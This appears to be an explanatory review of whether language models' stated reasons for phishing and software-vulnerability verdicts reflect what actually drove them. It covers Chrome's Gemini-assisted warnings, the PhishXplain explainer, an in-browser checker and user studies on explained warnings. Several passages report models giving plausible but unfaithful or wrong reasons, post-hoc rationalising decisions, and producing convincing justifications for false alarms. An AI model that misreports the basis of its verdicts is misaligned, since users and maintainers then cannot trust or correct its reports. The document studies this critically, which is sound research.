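# Do the Reasons a Language Model Gives for a Security Verdict Reflect What Drove It? Logos, Titles and Brand Colours in Phishing Warnings

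## Security verdicts, stated reasons and what makes a reason faithful

Phishing is an attempt to steal passwords, card numbers or other account information by posing as someone the victim trusts. Browsers, mail filters and corporate security teams try to catch it before it succeeds, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of this work. Like older filters, a language model can return a verdict, which is a label such as "phishing", "benign" or "uncertain". It can also give reasons in ordinary sentences, for example that the logo is a copy, or that the page title names a bank but the web address belongs to somebody else.

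Such sentences may describe how the model reached its verdict. But a reason can convince a reader, and even be true of the page, when something else drove the verdict.

### What a detector has to go on

The internet company Cloudflare's *What is a phishing attack?* explains that attackers often send victims to a web page that looks legitimate, such as a fake login page. People routinely enter passwords on the login pages of companies where they have accounts, so attackers copy a brand's name, logo, colours and layout. They choose the brand based on what the stolen password will open. Microsoft and Google were the most imitated brands in data from the security company Zscaler, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns*, and a password for either often gives access to several business services.

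An attacker can easily copy the look of a page, because every visitor's browser downloads the files that produce it. Taking over the real company's domain (the part of the web address that an owner registers) is much harder. Phishing pages therefore tend to have a brand-domain mismatch, where the page looks like one company's but its address is on a domain that company does not own.

A detector may receive the web address, the HTML (the source text of the page, with its forms, links and scripts), the title shown on the browser tab, a screenshot, or a logo cut out of the screenshot. Few detectors use all of these. Phishpedia, which predates the language-model approach, relies on logos, and its relative PhishIntention also needs a login form, as *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) points out. The Chromium Blog (2021) described how Chrome compares a page's colour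 profile, meaning the range and frequency of its colours, with the profiles of common pages. For some software, then, a page's colours could be an accurate reason for a security verdict.

Suppose a payment company called Brindlepay has a blue website. An attacker breaks into a small florist's website and adds a page with an exact copy of the Brindlepay logo, the title "Brindlepay: log in", and a header and button in Brindlepay's blue. The page has two fields, for an e-mail address and a password, and does not ask for a card number. The address bar shows the florist's domain. A detector correctly labels the page phishing.

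The fake page can be recognised by its combination of a Brindlepay login and an address that isn't Brindlepay's. Brindlepay's genuine login page has the same logo, title and blue, so none of these cues separates the two. The florist's address isn't enough by itself either, since the florist's other pages are harmless.

### Four questions about a reason

A reason is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. It is *grounded* if the things it names are present in the input. It is *faithful* if it names what influenced the verdict. It correctly identifies the threat if it names what makes the page dangerous.

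Suppose experiments on the detector show that the blue drove its verdict on the Brindlepay page. The detector labels the page benign when the blue is changed to green, but still labels it phishing when the page is moved to Brindlepay's own address. The table shows how four possible reasons would fare.

| Stated reason | Plausible? | Grounded? | Identifies the threat? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
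| The page shows Brindlepay's logo but sits at a florist's address | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The page asks for your card number | Yes | No | No | No |
| The page uses Brindlepay's shade of blue | Hardly | Yes | No | Yes |
| The page copies Brindlepay's colours at an address Brindlepay does not own | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

Suppose instead that the mismatch between logo and address drove the verdict. The reason in the top row becomes faithful and the one about the blue becomes unfaithful, although neither the page nor the wording has changed. This makes faithfulness harder to check than the other three properties. Readers can report whether a reason convinces them, anyone with the page open can check whether it is grounded, and a person who knows phishing can judge whether it identifies the threat. Faithfulness is a relation between the reason and the process that produced the verdict,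 so checking it requires evidence about that process.

It matters most to whoever maintains the detector. A maintainer who believes the top row will wrongly expect the detector to catch a green copy of the page, and will be puzzled when it flags a harmless shop that uses the same blue. Someone about to type a password may need only a correct verdict and a correct description of the danger.

Models do sometimes give ungrounded reasons. Cohen (2025), in *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis*, built a page checker around small language models that run inside the browser, and tested it on 100 malicious and 100 benign addresses. In one case, a model said a phishing page asked for credit card details when it asked only for e-mail credentials. Cohen suspected that words like "secure account" had triggered the error. A security expert rated a sample of the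 explanations on whether they named the right threat, mentioned the key evidence and were clear. The expert found 90 per cent "correct and sufficient", 8 per cent partly correct or vague, and about 2 per cent incorrect or invented. These ratings are decent evidence, from a small test, that the explanations were mostly grounded and described the danger properly, but they don't show what drove the verdicts.

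Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They credited the distinction to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) and to Herman, whose *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) separated "descriptive" explanations, which stay as close to the model as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that closeness to suit the reader.

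Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Many evaluations still ignore this. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

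They also argued that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so a determined critic will always find some input where it departs from the model. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. The reason in the bottom row of the table, for example, is partly faithful, because it names the colour that mattered along with an address that didn't.

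Even grading an explanation's faithfulness by degree requires something to compare it with. Sun (2026) observes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that there is no observable ground truth for a model's reasoning. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as changing the input and checking whether the answer and the explanation change together. Sun found that training a model to do better on one such measure did not reliably improve its scores on others, which suggests that the measures capture different things.

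### A right verdict with a wrong reason

In a real case from software security, the four questions have different answers. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in the C programming language that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called vulnerable. The flaw was in a call to strncpy, a routine that copies text, which could read past the end of the memory set aside for it. The model's report instead identified the flaw as a call to sprintf, which writes formatted text, and described the faulty strncpy call as "good practice". A developer who followed the report would probably change the sprintf call and leave the actual flaw in place.

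The stated reason is grounded, since the function does contain that sprintf call, and plausible, because sprintf without a length check is a well-known source of bugs. But it is wrong about the threat. We can't tell from the example whether it is faithful. The sprintf call may have triggered the verdict, in which case the model accurately reported the basis for a lucky guess, or something else may have triggered it.

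To find out how common this is, Lu and colleagues assembled root-cause reports for 4,998 known vulnerabilities and tested ten models on 114 of them whose causes human experts had verified. The ten included Claude Sonnet 4 rather than the 4.5 in the example. Each model saw both the flawed and the repaired code, once with a prompt that gave only the code and its context and once with a prompt that also named the type of flaw to look for. This produced 4,560 answers. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, then compared each stated cause with the true one.

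Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3 per cent) came with a wrong cause. The share was 34.6 per cent under the plain prompt and 26.1 per cent when the prompt named the type of flaw. The researchers checked 400 of GPT-5's judgements by hand and found errors in 9 per cent of its "mismatch" labels and 1.5 per cent of its "match" labels. If those rates hold for the correct verdicts, the true figure is nearer 29 per cent. The gap between flagging vulnerable code and giving the right cause was widest in small models. Under the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80 per cent of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10 per cent.

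These results come from older models answering a single prompt. In an exploratory test, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which can fetch further context from a code repository on their own, scored 78 and 81 per cent on a measure that counts a detection only when the reason is also correct. The 30 per cent figure therefore does not necessarily hold for other systems.

The study measures whether reasons identify the threat, but one of its experiments comes a little closer to measuring faithfulness. Lu and colleagues took 100 small test programs and changed them without altering the flaw, for example by renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. Under the plain prompt, the models' scores for correct reasoning fell by 26.7 per cent on average. Something other than the flaw was evidently influencing the output, and an explanation that discusses only the flaw omits that influence.

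### Where the reason stands in relation to the verdict

What one can expect from a reason depends partly on how the system produces it. Let $x$ be the page, $v$ the verdict and $r$ the reason. Sun writes the main orderings as probabilities, where $p(r \mid x, v)$ is the probability of a reason given the page and the verdict.

A model that gives its verdict before explaining it draws $v$ from $p(v \mid x)$ and then $r$ from $p(r \mid x, v)$. This order guarantees only that the wording of the reason had no effect on the verdict. The reason may still describe the real influences, since the same network produced both, but how often it does so is disputed. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that a model can introspect at all, because it writes an explanation by the same process as any other text and has no access to information about how it arrived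 at its prediction.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, reports an experiment in which models predicted another model's behaviour with and without that model's explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model in the test, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that self-explanations are pure invention. But even for those models about two thirds of the errors remained, and an average gain doesn't show that the reason given for a particular warning is faithful.

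If the model writes its reason before its verdict, the reason can influence the verdict. The model then draws $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$ and $v$ from $p(v \mid x, r)$, as it does when it writes a reasoning trace before its final answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) reserves the term "causal faithfulness" for cases where the prediction actually depends on the written reasoning, and notes that this requires at least that the explanation come first. Putting the explanation first doesn't guarantee that dependence, because the model still has access to the page $x$ when it writes its verdict and can base the verdict on the page alone.

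There is some evidence that models decide before they reason. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could often detect the decision before the reasoning began. When the researchers pushed that activity towards the other decision, behaviour flipped in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often rationalised the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests a possible explanation, which is that working the answer out again wastes computation when a model is already confident. If that is right, one would most expect the reasoning to play no part in the verdict when a phishing page is blatant.

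The evidence is mixed. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test that stopped models after each step of their reasoning and asked for the answer immediately. The answer was rarely available early and built up over the steps. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that being able to read an answer from a model's internal activity does not show when the model committed to it. Both patterns probably exist, in a mix that depends on the task and its difficulty. When a security tool writes its reasons before its verdict, that order alone doesn't show which pattern occurred.

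A separate explainer is a model that writes reasons for a verdict reached by another system. *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025) introduces one called PhishXplain, a small language model that writes the text of phishing warnings. One system computes $v = f(x)$, and the explainer draws $r$ from its own distribution $q(r \mid x, v)$. The explainer can be very good at pointing out what is wrong with a page, but unless it receives some record of how the detector worked, it can only infer the detector's grounds from the page and the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg used a similar design, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, as their example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. On the Brindlepay page, an explainer would very likely mention the florist's address, whatever the detector had based its verdict on.

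The tightest link between reasons and verdict comes from computing the verdict from the reasons alone. The model draws $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, and a fixed rule or a second model then calculates $v = g(r)$. Because this last step does not use the page, the page can affect the verdict only through the stated reasons. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes an older version of the idea, in which one network selects passages from a text and a second network receives only those passages. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, applies the idea to security by computing a malware verdict from the model's stated claims. The design guarantees that the stated claims produced the verdict, but not that they are true, and Choi is explicit that it does not reveal the model's internal reasoning.

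A rule might label a page as phishing when the model makes at least two damaging claims about it. For the Brindlepay page, the model lists the florist's address and a request for a card number. The page makes no such request, but the claim is still faithful to the verdict because the page would have passed without it. The rule also cannot show why the model made its claims, so a model that reacted only to the page's blue colour could still have listed both.

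## Chrome's warnings and PhishXplain, a separate model that explains them

### What Gemini contributes to a warning

Chrome warns people about dangerous websites through Google's Safe Browsing service. Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome* describes two levels of protection. Under Standard protection, the default, Chrome checks a disguised part of each web address against lists of sites Google knows to be dangerous. Under Enhanced protection, Chrome sends Google the full address and a small sample of the page's content so Safe Browsing can catch pages not yet on any list.

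In 2025 Google added a language model to Enhanced protection to help detect tech support scams, in which scammers use a web page to persuade visitors that their computer has a serious fault and then sell them a fake repair. According to *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025), Chrome ran Gemini Nano, a small model stored on the user's device, when a page behaved in ways typical of these scams, such as using a browser function that captures the keyboard. Chrome gave the model the page's contents and prompted it for "security signals", such as the page's intent. Chrome then sent these signals to Safe Browsing, which combined them with other information about the site and issued the verdict.

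Google later moved the analysis to its own servers. Jasika Bawa announced the change in October 2026, in a post that Windows 11 Forum reprinted as *Google Chrome latest defenses against evolving web scams*. The more powerful Gemini model on the servers covers fake antivirus and browser-update scams as well as tech support scams. It analyses which brand a page represents, the page's purpose and how likely it is to be a scam. Safe Browsing still issues the final verdict, based on Gemini's analysis, the domain's reputation and "other security signals".

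We can write the verdict as $v = F(b, i, s, d, z)$, where $b$, $i$ and $s$ are the brand, intent and scam score from Gemini, $d$ is the domain's reputation and $z$ is everything else. Bawa does not explain how $F$ weighs these inputs. Quoting Gemini's output as the reason for a verdict would therefore identify some of the inputs without showing which of them mattered.

For the Brindlepay page, Gemini would probably return "Brindlepay" as the brand and collecting login details as the intent. The florist's domain, however, may have years of harmless history, which would count in the page's favour. If Chrome still warned the visitor, the reason might have been the brand, the scam score or something in $z$. People outside Google can't tell whether $z$ includes the colour comparison that Chrome's developers described in 2021. The scam score's basis is also uncertain, because nothing guarantees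 that Gemini derives it from the brand and intent it reports.

Chrome also controls which pages reach Gemini, submitting page text only when a site shows "high-confidence scam indicators". Those indicators therefore help cause any verdict that depends on Gemini. Under the 2025 version, a fake Brindlepay page that did not interfere with the keyboard might never have reached the model.

The process can differ even between two people who see the same warning about the same page. Bawa and colleagues noted that dangerous sites discovered through Enhanced protection are added to the lists that protect everyone else. One visitor may get a warning because Safe Browsing has just analysed the page with Gemini's help, while a later visitor with Standard protection gets it because the address is now on a list. The same description of the danger would serve both visitors, but a faithful account of the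 verdict would have to be different for each.

### What users and site owners learn

The October post also introduced a second kind of warning for people with Enhanced protection. Chrome still shows a full-page red warning for known malicious pages. The new suspicious-site warning is for pages where Safe Browsing has only a "lower confidence verdict". Bawa wrote that it appears when a page "exhibits deceptive patterns commonly associated with known malicious sites".

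*Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a pop-up that tells the user the site might not be safe and offers a choice between going back and marking the site as safe. According to *Chrome passa a avisar antes de entrares em sites suspeitos* (Pixel Magazine, 2026), the page stays visible but dimmed behind the pop-up, and the user can also continue to it. *Google says Chrome’s Safe Browsing Enhanced Protection mode makes users 10x safer* (Li, 2026) places the warning in the address bar. Neither these accounts nor Bawa's post mentions a reason specific to the page, such as a copied logo or a misleading title. The new warning has its own format, icon, colour and text, which show how sure Google is but not what it found.

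One advantage of a vague warning is that it is unlikely to give the wrong reasons for the verdict. If the only explanation is that a page resembles known scams, that explanation is almost certainly faithful, because Google bases the label on that resemblance. But it is little help to a user who wants to check the warning.

The owner of a wrongly flagged site may learn even less. Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, points out that Google's post doesn't list the deceptive patterns, give the threshold between "suspicious" and "dangerous", or explain how an owner would find out about the label or how Google would review a mistake. Google may handle such cases through existing channels, but the post doesn't mention any. Rijo is concerned with landing pages that can look like scams even when they belong to a legitimate but pushy advertiser,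 because they use countdown timers, urgent wording and download buttons that resemble system prompts.

Chrome will probably flag more sites wrongly, since Bawa expects the softer warning to let it display "a higher volume of protective warnings". Google advertises that Enhanced protection makes people ten times safer than Standard protection does. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes*, reports that this figure compares the average number of warnings users see in each mode. False alarms would therefore raise the figure too.

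### How PhishXplain builds an explanation

PhishXplain adds the page-specific reasons that these warnings lack. Sayak Saha Roy, Cesar Torres and Shirin Nilizadeh of the University of Texas at Arlington describe it in *Explain, Don’t Just Warn!*. It leaves detection to existing products and replaces their generic warnings with a list of suspicious features and an annotated screenshot. It works in five steps:

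1. A browser extension watches the current tab for a warning from one of five products: Google Safe Browsing, Bitdefender TrafficLight, Norton Safe Web, Avast Online Security or Trend Micro Toolbar. When a warning appears, the extension sends the page's address and source code to a program on the same computer, and shows a holding page in the meantime.
2. The program puts numbered markers around ten kinds of page element, including headings, paragraphs, links, forms, input boxes and buttons. The web address becomes element 0.
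3. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, reads the marked-up code and consults a table of 26 common phishing features. It picks up to four features and identifies the elements that show them.
4. For each feature, a second prompt gives the model the code of those elements and a sentence template with blanks. The template for spelling errors has blanks for two examples, followed by a fixed remark that typos on a site asking for information often indicate phishing. The model fills the blanks with details from the page.
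5. The program draws coloured boxes around the chosen elements, takes a screenshot and sends it to the browser with the finished sentences.

The process takes about five seconds, and the page's contents never leave the user's computer. The researchers chose the fixed table and templates because small models tend to invent features and to give different answers on different runs. To build the table, two coders noted what a visitor could see on 1,000 phishing sites from PhishTank, a public list of reported phishing addresses. All but two of the sites had four features or fewer, so the warning lists at most four.

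PhishXplain receives no information about why the detector flagged a page. It starts only after a product has flagged the page, so its verdict input $v$ is always "phishing" and its distribution $q(r \mid x, v)$ depends only on the page. If Norton flagged a page because of its address and Bitdefender flagged the same page because of a script, PhishXplain would draw its explanation from the same distribution in both cases.

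The researchers chose this design for practical reasons. They say tools like Safe Browsing rely mainly on lists built from crawlers and human reports, and a report often contains only the address, so for many pages there may be no recorded reasons to pass on. More advanced detectors analyse screenshots with neural networks, whose decisions are hard to interpret. Established methods for estimating which inputs influenced such a decision need a lot of computing power, and the researchers consider the results too technical for most users.

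The choice of page elements also limits which reasons PhishXplain can give. The ten kinds of element do not include images, the page title or the style rules that set colours. Llama 3.2 3B processes only text, so its only evidence of a copied logo would be something like a file name or a written description in the code. A box might still contain the logo if the logo is inside a marked link. But a detector such as Phishpedia, which recognises the logo itself, would base its verdict on visual evidence that PhishXplain's model does not receive.

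### The field test

From 2 February to 4 March 2025, the researchers had an automated copy of Chrome visit 8,752 addresses that PhishTank listed as verified phishing. Safe Browsing flagged 7,091 of them, and PhishXplain produced warnings for 6,659 of those, or 94 per cent. The warnings contained 19,024 indicators, nearly three per page.

The researchers drew 500 of the flagged sites at random and checked all 1,368 indicators for them by hand. They judged 1,316 (96 per cent) correct. Each warning had at most four indicators, so the 52 errors must fall on between 13 and 52 sites, or about 3 to 10 per cent of the sample.

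PhishXplain produced no warning for 432 of the flagged pages. The researchers attribute these gaps to attacks that show the visitor nothing suspicious, for example by misusing a login service's redirects. The model may also have overlooked some visible cues. In either case, Safe Browsing had grounds for its verdict that PhishXplain did not find. The same could be true of many of the 6,659 pages that did get a warning, where the model could write about visible cues instead.

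Every page in the test was a verified phishing page, so the results don't show what happens when the detector flags a harmless one. The first prompt asks the model to find malicious elements, and many harmless pages have misspellings, urgent offers and forms that ask for personal details, so the model would probably find something to report. The visitor would then see a false alarm supported by specific observations, some of which might be accurate. For the pushy but legitimate landing page in Rijo's example, PhishXplain could point to a countdown timer that is actually on the page.

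### What the reliability score measures

Before the field test, the researchers compared eight models on 100 phishing pages. Two expert coders examined each page's address, screenshot and source code and graded the models' output in four ways. The researchers averaged the four grades, with the miss rate subtracted from 1 so that a higher number is always better, and multiplied the average by ten. This is the same as:

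$$R = 2.5 \times (\text{CFR} + \text{AA} + \text{CSA} + 1 - \text{FMR})$$

The table defines each component and gives the results for the model the researchers chose and for a smaller one they rejected.

| Component | What it measures | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct feature rate (CFR) | Share of the named features that are on the page | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Feature miss rate (FMR) | Share of the cues on the coders' own list that the model left out | 0.04 | 0.07 |
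| Artifact accuracy (AA) | Share of the correctly named features whose blanks contain accurate details | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Code snippet accuracy (CSA) | Share of the named features that the model located correctly in the code | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Reliability ($R$) | Overall score out of 10 | 9.1 | 7.4 |

In the researchers' example, the model lists spelling errors, a request for sensitive data, a threat and a fake countdown timer as features of a page. Only the first three are on the page, so CFR is 3/4. The coders found only those three cues, so FMR is 0. The model filled in the details correctly for two of the three real features, so AA is 2/3, and it located two of the four listed features in the code, so CSA is 1/2. The score is $2.5 \times (0.75 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 1 - 0) = 7.3$.

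CFR, AA and CSA compare the explanation with the page, and FMR compares it with the cues a human can see there. None of the four measures involves the detector, so the scores would be the same if another product, or a random process, had flagged the page instead of Safe Browsing.

Suppose PhishXplain explains the fake Brindlepay page by naming the florist's address and the request for a password. The coders agree that these are the page's two visible cues, and the model has filled in the details and drawn the boxes correctly. The explanation would score 10 out of 10 even if the detector had reacted only to Brindlepay's shade of blue.

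The score is lenient even as a measure of grounding. Llama 3.2 1B scored 7.4 although almost two thirds of the features it named were not on the page. Averaging hides this failure, and AA excludes invented features. The smaller model's CSA of 0.80 is also puzzling, since there should be no correct place in the code for a feature that isn't on the page. The separate components are more useful than the total, and they are good for the model that PhishXplain uses. The field test's 96 per cent is higher than that model's earlier CFR of 87 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both figures support the conclusion that most of the cues in a PhishXplain warning are really on the page.

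### Teaching people the cues

The main argument for PhishXplain is educational and doesn't depend on faithfulness. Detectors miss some phishing pages, and evasive ones can stay active for hours or days before a tool catches them. Someone who lands on such a page has only their own judgement, which generic warnings do little to improve. The researchers want each explained warning to teach people what to look for, using a real example when it matters to them. They also argue that attackers can disguise a page's inner workings in many ways but have to show the victim a limited set of deceptive cues. If so, lessons from one phishing page should carry over to others. The researchers tested this in a study with 150 people.

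For this purpose, a cue must be on the page and be a good sign of phishing, but it doesn't need to have influenced the detector. Learning to compare the logo with the address is valuable to a visitor even if Safe Browsing flagged that page because its address was on a list.

The audit gives good evidence that the cues are present, but it says less about how well they separate phishing pages from harmless ones. The value of a cue $c$ as a sign of phishing depends on the ratio

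$$\frac{P(c \mid \text{phishing})}{P(c \mid \text{benign})}$$

Brindlepay's logo on a florist's domain has a very high ratio, because it almost never occurs on an honest page. A request for a password has a ratio close to 1 among login pages, because they all ask for one. The researchers compiled their 26 features from phishing sites alone, so they can roughly estimate the numerator, which is how common each feature is on phishing pages, but not the denominator, which is how common it is on honest ones. Some of the features may therefore teach people to distrust ordinary pages.

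The researchers sometimes claim more than this argument supports. In their abstract, they describe PhishXplain as "clearly articulating why a site is flagged as malicious", but PhishXplain never receives the detector's reasons for flagging a site. It would be accurate to say that PhishXplain explains why a page looks dangerous.

The difference matters to site owners. Suppose a detector flags a harmless shop because its blue resembles Brindlepay's, but PhishXplain attributes the warning to two spelling mistakes and a form that asks for a phone number. If the owner corrects the spelling and removes the form, the warning will stay, because neither affected the detector's verdict.

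### One model for the verdict and the reasons

Cohen's in-browser page checker uses the same model to judge a page and to explain the judgement. The checker first searches the page's scripts for suspicious code, then loads the page in an isolated frame for a few seconds and records network requests, new form fields and visible text. A small language model receives summaries of this evidence in several prompts and returns verdicts, risk scores and lists of indicators. The best small model tested, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, correctly classified 94 of 100 malicious pages and 90 of 100 benign ones.

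This arrangement removes one obstacle to faithfulness, because the model that writes the reasons has also judged the page. But in the phishing prompts that Cohen prints, the structured answer starts with a true-or-false verdict and lists the indicators later, so the listed indicators cannot influence that verdict.

Some of the explanations' wording may come from the prompt. One printed prompt contains a checklist of phishing indicators, including "Password fields without proper security", and almost the same phrase appears in the explanations for a fake Facebook page and a fake Microsoft login. The model may have checked for this problem and found it on both pages, or it may have repeated the checklist item because it sounded suitable. To find out, one could delete the item from the prompt and see whether the verdict changes along with the explanation.

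The parts of an answer can also contradict each other. Cohen shows the model's analysis of github.com, a genuine site where programmers share code. The model returned "false" for phishing and explained that the domain was well known and its properties normal. But in the same answer it gave the site a legitimacy score of 20 out of 100, where a low score means the site is suspicious. The verdict and the score can't both reflect the assessment in the explanation.

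The checker's final label depends on both the evidence found on the page and the model's verdict. Cohen assigns a weight to each piece of evidence, for example medium risk for a hidden frame and high risk for a script that sends data elsewhere, and the model's verdict then adjusts the result. A page that the model classifies as benign can still be labelled "benign with warnings". The model's reasons could therefore be completely faithful to its verdict and still leave out part of what produced the label on the screen. Safe Browsing uses Gemini in the same way, as a source of some of the evidence for a decision made outside the model.

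Cohen does not say how many explanations the security expert's 90 per cent rating is based on, and the rating did not test what influenced the verdict. Cohen also may not have matched explanations with evidence strictly. Cohen says the explanation of the fake Facebook page identified data exfiltration and a hidden frame, but neither is among the six reasons printed for that page, which concern the web address, the hosting service, the page title and missing security settings.

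To prevent invented details, Cohen proposes instructing the model to describe only what it observed in the data and linking each statement to the code or text that prompted it. The instruction would improve grounding. The links could do more if they came from an experiment, but a link supplied by the model itself would be one more stated reason. Cohen saved copies of the test pages and could rerun the checker on them, so it would have been possible to test whether changing a title or removing a password field changed the verdict, but the paper reports no such test.

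## What explained warnings do to the people who read them

The educational argument for PhishXplain assumes that people heed explained warnings and learn from them. One experiment tested whether explanations keep people away from phishing links, and another tested whether readers get better at spotting phishing by themselves.

### Keeping people away from phishing links

Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, examined whether language models could replace the experts who write explanations for e-mail warnings. They told 750 participants that the study was a trial of a new e-mail program. Each participant worked through a fictional office worker's inbox, which held 12 genuine e-mails and two phishing ones. Clicking a phishing link brought up a warning with a short explanation, a button for going back and a less prominent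 link for continuing. The researchers also had the program show a warning for one genuine e-mail, to imitate a false alarm.

One of the five groups of 150 people read explanations written by experts. The other four each read explanations by either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B, in one of two styles. A *feature-based* explanation points out something suspicious and describes the danger. For a fake Instagram message, Claude wrote that the link showed a string of numbers instead of "instagram.com", and that attackers would take over the account of anyone who entered their details. A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have made the e-mail safe. For the same message, Claude wrote that the e-mail would have been safe if the link had used Instagram's actual website name, and gave an example of such a link. The experts' explanations were all feature-based.

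The main measure was the click-through rate, the share of displayed warnings that participants clicked past to reach the site. Entries in this table given as a range or marked "about" follow from the other averages in the paper.

| Explanation | All warnings | Phishing e-mails | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, feature-based | 9.9% | about 10% | 9.8% |
| Claude, feature-based | 9.4% | 7.5% | 13–14% |
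| Llama, feature-based | 14.6% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| Both models, feature-based | 12.0% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Both models, counterfactual | 11.4% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

Cau and colleagues' conclusion that Claude can replace the experts without loss of protection is too strong. Claude may well be as good as the experts, but the experiment can't rule out that it is noticeably worse. They base their conclusion on the lack of a significant difference between the two groups' rates, but each group saw at most 450 warnings, so the margin of error on the half-point difference is about four points either way, which is a lot when the rates are around 10 per cent. The expert group's results also came from an earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned between that group and the others.

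The evidence for a difference between the two models is suggestive. On the phishing e-mails, people clicked past Llama's feature-based warnings almost twice as often as Claude's. A test across all three feature-based groups gave p = 0.05, but the direct comparison between Claude and Llama gave p = 0.084. Warning style made no detectable difference (p = 0.827 for all warnings and 0.724 for the phishing e-mails).

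Participants also rated Llama's explanations easier to understand than the experts', in both the feature-based style (p = 0.002) and the counterfactual style (p = 0.005). Ratings of trust and perceived risk did not differ significantly between groups. Llama had the clearest explanations but also the highest click-through rate. Cau and colleagues suspect that Llama's neutral tone made the danger seem smaller, whereas Claude's explanations described consequences such as a stolen account. That is a reasonable guess, but the difference in clicks may be due to chance.

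No group saw a warning without an explanation, so the experiment compares kinds of explanation and doesn't show that explaining helps. For evidence that it does, Cau and colleagues rely on an earlier experiment by Greco and colleagues, in which feature-based explanations cut the click-through rate on phishing e-mails from 20.8 to 11.8 per cent (p = 0.032).

None of these results depends on what drove the verdict, because the researchers chose the feature for each explanation and named it in the prompt. The counterfactual explanations do include the claim that the detector would have passed the e-mail if the link had been different. One could test that claim by changing the link and running a detector again, but the result would not affect the click-through rates.

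### Convincing reasons for a false alarm

The false alarm concerned a genuine Facebook security message with a link labelled "protect your account", which led to facebook.com. Llama's feature-based explanation still called the link "an imitation of the original Facebook link" and included the full address next to this claim. Claude's warned that attackers use such links to make people think they are going to Facebook when they aren't.

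Only about 10 to 14 per cent of readers ignored the false alarm and carried on to the site. With Llama's feature-based explanations, the rate was practically the same as for real phishing, so there was no sign that these readers could tell the false alarm from the real attacks.

Cau and colleagues misread their own result on false alarms. In their methods, they say a higher click-through rate is better for a false alarm because it means readers have recognised the mistake. But they later present the lower rate for counterfactual explanations as an advantage, and recommend these explanations where false alarms are likely. By their own rule, the counterfactual explanations did worse, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.288).

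The researchers rejected Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro because they could not get either model to explain why the genuine e-mail was phishing. That made sense for an experiment that needed a false alarm, but in a real product, a model that doesn't justify a wrong verdict could be useful, since the missing explanation might alert someone to the mistake.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers had more encouraging results on false alarms. *APOLLO* (Desolda, Greco and Viganò, 2024) introduced a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT models to classify e-mails and write warnings about them. Twenty people each read four of its warnings and rated them on five-point scales. Average scores for understanding were between 4.75 and 4.9, higher than a previous study had found for an expert-written warning and for the standard warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. All four warnings also scored higher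 than the expert-written one for interest. Average trust scores were between 3.8 and 4.25, and were significantly higher than those for the older warnings in only a few of the comparisons.

One of the four warnings was a false alarm about a genuine Facebook message, again with a link labelled "protect your account". APOLLO had correctly classified the message as genuine, so the researchers had to force it to write a wrong explanation. This warning received the lowest trust score, 3.8. About 62 per cent of participants thought it meant they should not continue, compared with 76 per cent for each of the other three. Desolda and colleagues took this as a sign that such explanations help people to identify false alarms.

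That conclusion goes well beyond the data. The ratings of the four warnings did not differ significantly. Each warning also came with a different e-mail, so the Facebook message itself, rather than the faulty explanation, could have caused the lower score. Participants only rated the warnings and did not have to decide whether to click. The 750-person experiment did measure clicks, and gave the idea little support.

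### Learning to judge pages without a warning

*Explain, Don't Just Warn!* directly tested whether people learn from explained warnings. In its user study, 150 people in the United States first answered 20 questions about their security habits and knowledge. They then saw four phishing sites with warnings and had to write down why they thought each site was phishing. Half saw PhishXplain's explained warnings, and the other half saw the generic Safe Browsing warning. Finally, everyone judged screenshots of eight more sites, four phishing and four genuine, without any warnings.

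| Result | Explained warnings | Generic warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites judged correctly | 87% | 60% |
| Genuine sites judged correctly | 74% | 65% |
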